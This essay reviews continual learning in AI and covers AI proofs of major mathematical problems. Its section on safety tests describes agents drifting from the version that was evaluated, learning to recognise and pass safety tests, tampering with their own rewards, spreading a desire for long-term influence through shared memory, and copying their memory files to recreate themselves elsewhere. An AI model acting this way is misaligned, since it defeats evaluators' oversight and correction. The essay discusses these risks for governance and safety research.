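Changing the weights has its own drawbacks. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that its method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary finetuning and about four times as long. The method also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context, and it struggles when the model has to answer in a fundamentally different way.

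### Notes, weights or a new design?

Some people expect longer contexts and better notes to be enough for most jobs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn at work, attributes to HunterJay the view that such methods could automate most office work. Much of what a new employee learns is procedures and facts about clients, which text can record well. The success of full histories in *Continual Learning Bench* also supports this view, although even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

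Others think the weights have to change. *vSFT* (2026) argues that people improve through changes in their neural connections, not through an ever-growing context. But this is only an analogy, and a computer may not need to store knowledge where a brain does. Byrnes's argument about concepts that build on one another is stronger, but it mainly concerns people or machines that invent new fields. Someone could accept it and still expect a model to do an accountant's job by keeping notes.

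At Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed want to build a new design. They argue from their big world hypothesis that a mind much simpler than the world can have only rough approximations of it, and must keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. A note seems unlikely to replace an ability that basic.

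The hypothesis gives good reason to expect that useful systems will need to keep learning, but it doesn't settle where they should store what they learn, since notes about a particular client also adapt a system to its part of the world. Oak Lab is following Sutton's twelve-step Alberta Plan, in which continual learning in deep networks is only the second step and the later steps are about discovering abstractions. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, and thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that.

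Sutton expects people to copy an experienced robot and let the copy go on learning, rather than have every future robot learn from scratch. Copying would make lasting learning much more valuable to a company than it is to an animal, but it would also spread mistakes.

### What happens to safety tests

Safety testers currently examine a fixed model, and customers use that same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it refuses less often. Nobody has attacked it, but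 the tests done before release no longer show how it behaves.

The assistant is hypothetical, but the problem already exists on a smaller scale, since finetuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Safety training and other abilities share the same weights, so a method that lets a model forget one can let it forget the other. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could deliberately corrupt a model through what they teach it. Lawfare warns that a bias the developer had removed could return while the model is in use.

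An agent's values could shift too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares agents to people whose jobs change them, such as professionals who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour. An agent might also notice a conflict between two of its goals, such as honesty and helpfulness, and decide that one matters more. A model without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a continual learner could keep it and build on it.

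If many copies of a model share a memory, one copy's conclusion could reach the rest. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with that desire has a reason to spread it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report to discuss this danger explicitly. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 3.1 did not.

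The severity of these risks depends largely on how far an agent can move from the version that passed the tests, and on whether people can read what it has learned. Someone who finds a harmful note in an agent's memory can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. If a developer has kept dangerous information out of the training data, a filter can also check readable memory for any the agent saved after release. But an agent that stores what it learns as text could copy its files and recreate its personality elsewhere without stealing any weights.

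*vSFT* falls between the two approaches. It builds on adapters that people can store and edit as text. A second network turns this text into weight changes when needed. The text is a readable record, but it may not be enough to predict what the resulting weights will do.

Continual learning could also make agents safer. A developer who caught a mistake could correct it quickly and permanently, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. One reader of the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it writes. The same reader thought the essay should have discussed agents that tamper with their own rewards, and its authors agreed that continual learning makes such tampering more likely. The authors also doubt that a method that works well for teaching skills will necessarily work for values.

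They think companies probably won't give the public access to agents that can change without limit in ways nobody can read. Companies might instead keep such agents for their own research and release tested snapshots of them. This would protect customers, but the untested versions would still be in use inside the company.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on how much a system can change before it must be tested again, and detailed logs of what it has learned. Another option is to separate the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour, though today's models have no such division. One problem with constant testing is that a system that learns from everything may learn to recognise and pass the tests. Testers could also give a model an artificial memory before release, but Mallen thinks it would be hard to imitate months of connected events.

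Researchers might avoid some of these problems by monitoring the network's internal features. If they knew which features make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods for finding such features assume that the weights are fixed, so researchers would first have to learn how to track a feature while the weights change.

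## Can models go beyond what people already know?

If language models only copied human knowledge, they should not be able to go beyond it. But a model can outperform every person it learned from without discovering anything that nobody knew. This is easier than making a new discovery, and models trained only to imitate people did it years ago. In autumn 2026, AI systems also began to settle famous questions that no person had been able to answer.

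### Better than any of its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They started with about a billion games and kept only those by players below a certain rating. One network never saw a player rated above 1000, yet it played at about 1450. The usual formula for ratings gives its expected score against the best players it had learned from as

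$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-450/400}} \approx 93\%$$

It played this well only when the software picked its most probable move instead of drawing moves at random. A setting called temperature, τ, controls this by changing each move's probability *p* to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the others make six different mistakes, 10% each. At a temperature of τ = 1, the network copies these proportions and finds the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 73% at τ = 0.5 and to almost 100% near zero, so lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that without a lower temperature, at least one of the teachers always does as well on average as the imitator. In the chess games, most of the advantage came from a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

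Voting doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them chose the same bad move, a low temperature would make the network choose it every time. This may be why a network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them, since their moves in common positions varied less than those of weaker players. Voting also can only select moves that some player already makes. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only that a model can remove its teachers' errors, not that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

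### Answers that nobody had

Most computer scientists would probably have said that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any combination of values for *n* yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis was that every method would also need exponentially many steps in the hardest cases, at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed number *c* above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

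In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for the company's own refutation ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with no human input. These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that language models only predict what a person would say. Papers on the subject routinely assumed the hypothesis, so a model that repeated what experts write would have defended it.

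OpenAI had already proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It is disputed how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove the harder result that the speeds can become infinite without an outside force.

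### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which thin out along the number line in an irregular way. A simple formula, Li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. If π(x) is the actual number, the hypothesis implies that for every *x* above 2,657,

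$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

Up to a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem was the same as a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined beforehand. This was necessary because a checker can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what people think it does.

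Claude did this with Alpöge's help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Alpöge's note on how the two divided the work. Alpöge had Claude combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, then guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

Their argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation without finding them. Suppose an equation has *N* solutions, and somebody constructs a polynomial of degree *d* that has a zero repeated *m* times at each of them. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so

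$$N \times m \le d, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

The limit gets tighter as the number of repeats grows, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude built a substitute from a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the proof's central conflict as one between divisibility and size. In the simplest case, a positive whole number divisible by 2<sup>100</sup> can't be smaller than 2<sup>100</sup>, so a separate argument that the number must be small limits what is possible.

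A person therefore chose the direction, and the model found key steps that the person hadn't foreseen. The code doesn't show who thought of what, so the only evidence for this is the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he had little reason to exaggerate his confusion. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports his admission, in a footnote, that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

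The work also built on another company's AI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI made an announcement about a determinant based on Stepanov's ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, OpenAI announced that day that its model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. Forty-one days later, Alpöge and Claude reached their most general theorem, which covers a wider family of functions.

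### Did the proof need new concepts?

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Five weeks before the proof came out, Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI and that people and AI might make progress on it together by about 2050.

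So far the proof looks more like a new connection between established subjects, linking prime numbers to elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. With Claude's help, Zador compared five computer-checked proofs and found that this one drew on the most fields, about 12 out of 35. When one of its steps used another, the two came from different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share. This is only rough evidence, because Zador isn't a mathematician and software sorted the steps largely by the names of files and results. The original code also contained a lot of unnecessary material, which could have made the proof's range of fields look wider.

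Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. A model that has read the literature of every field can look for combinations of ideas that no single mathematician would know enough to try. If that explains the proof, a model can discover something nobody knew using only existing human ideas. This would fit Sergey Levine's view that models copied the products of human thought, but it would also show that copying them doesn't prevent discovery.

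Claude's work on two well-known problems in computer science fits this explanation. An internal Claude model found faster methods for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had been pursuing the same approach since 2019, but they had tried it on mathematical objects for which it didn't work. A publicly available Claude model later needed only two short prompts to get the result from the computer scientists' unpublished notes and two older papers, though by then the person writing the prompts knew which papers mattered.

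Mathematicians are more cautious about the Riemann proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the earlier quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together, whereas the new proof seemed to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to know how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough. The proof may contain a new concept that nobody has recognised yet.

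Many mathematicians care more about such concepts than about the answer. In September, before this proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding. They also said that companies harm mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University similarly complained that the Riemann proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

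These are good reasons to doubt that AI has mastered mathematics as people practise it, but not to think that it copied the answer. Even if people had supplied most of the tools, no one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a model could have imitated.

### Experiments and the physical world

Sutton could accept all of this, because he thinks mathematics, unlike learning about the physical world, needs only computation. If he is right, the same models should do much worse on problems that require experiments.

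Language models do well at one kind of experiment, those in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 24 experts and to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran the experiments. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

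This is a big change from Guiomar and colleagues' button game, in which models drew conclusions as well as people did but chose worse tests. But the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much models improved. A model's training data includes a huge number of papers about training neural networks, but none about which of four buttons is the odd one out. The training experiments also fall between mathematics and the physical world. Nobody can work out the result of a training run beforehand, so the model has to learn from it, but the run happens inside a computer and anyone can repeat it.

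Protein design is a harder test of Sutton's distinction, because laboratory experiments can show whether a molecule binds to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs succeeded, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

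A success rate of 11% is more useful than it sounds. If the designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them will find at least one that binds with probability

$$1 - 0.89^{20} \approx 90\%$$

So models can produce things that are new to everybody and work in the physical world. But the result is little evidence that they can learn from consequences, which was Sutton's point. Biologists have published a lot about which protein shapes bind to what, and a model could apply that knowledge without learning from its failures. Stronger evidence would come from giving a model the results of each round and measuring whether its next designs succeed more often than those of a model that hasn't seen the results.

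These successes all came on tasks with a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, which also makes reinforcement learning easier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Understanding AI likewise says the ability to prove great theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that can solve the hardest problems there might still struggle to plan a wedding.

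Claude did better than the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's open-ended research problems, which doesn't fit neatly with a chasm between mathematics and the physical world. But each problem still ended in something the researchers could measure. If the chasm is real, it probably depends more on how quickly and clearly a result shows whether an idea was good than on the subject.

### Discovery that doesn't run out

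A single discovery, however impressive, doesn't show that a system can keep making them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition of a system that can. It produces a series of things, such as designs, theorems or strategies, and an observer tries to predict each one from those that came before. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after studying the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

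- Its output stays new. However much the observer has studied, there is always a later item that is harder to predict than the ones before it: for every *T* > *t* there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- The observer can learn from it. Studying more of the series makes any later item easier to predict: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A television that shows only random static does not count as novel, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays new, but the observer learns nothing from earlier channels about the next one. Whether something is new and learnable also depends on the observer. An engineering student can learn from aircraft designs that would mean nothing to a mouse and might already be familiar to an alien with far more knowledge.

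By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human Go players. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised them, and they could improve by studying its games, but it couldn't discover anything outside Go. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent gained new skills for about a month of training before they began to run out. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its network.

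Mathematicians complain about the Riemann proof largely because they can't yet learn from it, but that is starting to change. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. It also corrects the widely repeated story that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge admitted was a joke. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof. Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the guide still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. If this work succeeds, people should find later results of the same kind easier to follow, as the definition requires. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians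 should give more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Steven Byrnes imagines sealing that data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world inside but no contact with the real one. He thinks human geniuses would come out with whole new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights wouldn't, because each new field would depend on concepts that the models couldn't absorb from their notes. He accepts that future models might match what the human geniuses could do in one minute.

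The results of autumn 2026 took days or weeks, much more than a minute but far less than a century. They built on earlier work to some extent. OpenAI's announcement of 6 October came first in Alpöge's timeline, and on 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann method to further families of functions. Root.cz notes that the extension assumes three results from outside the code, which people still had to compare with the published theorems. This chain of results is short, and people chose at least some of the problems. It would be strong evidence against Byrnes if it grew much longer without human help and the later proofs depended on concepts that models had invented.

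Even then, mathematics would be the easiest subject for models in a sealed data centre, because a proof checker can run inside it. However long they reasoned, they could not discover facts about real cells or materials that their virtual world left out.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test with a clearer result. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes it as training a system only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system could build on Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity and Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces from the 1850s, but it would have to come up with the new concept that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

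Examiners could check the answer with numbers. General relativity predicts that the long axis of a planet's orbit turns slightly on every trip round the sun, in addition to the effect of the other planets. The extra angle is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury, this adds up to about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had measured the discrepancy long before 1911 and couldn't explain it.

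This test wouldn't work on Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, because people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then. A model with an earlier cut-off would have less text to train on, and one as weak as Talkie would probably fail even if language models in general can invent concepts, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A success would be very strong evidence that a model can form a deep new concept, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data and the examiners' questions didn't hint at the answer. It wouldn't show that a model can learn from its own experiments, because the observations it needed were already in print.

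After GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said it was exploring how its next benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. The scoring will have to change, because nobody can specify a good invention in advance the way a game's designers specify a winning state. Hughes and colleagues' definition suggests scoring a series of inventions by whether an observer keeps being surprised by them and learning from them, but someone would still have to choose the observer and decide what is worth learning.
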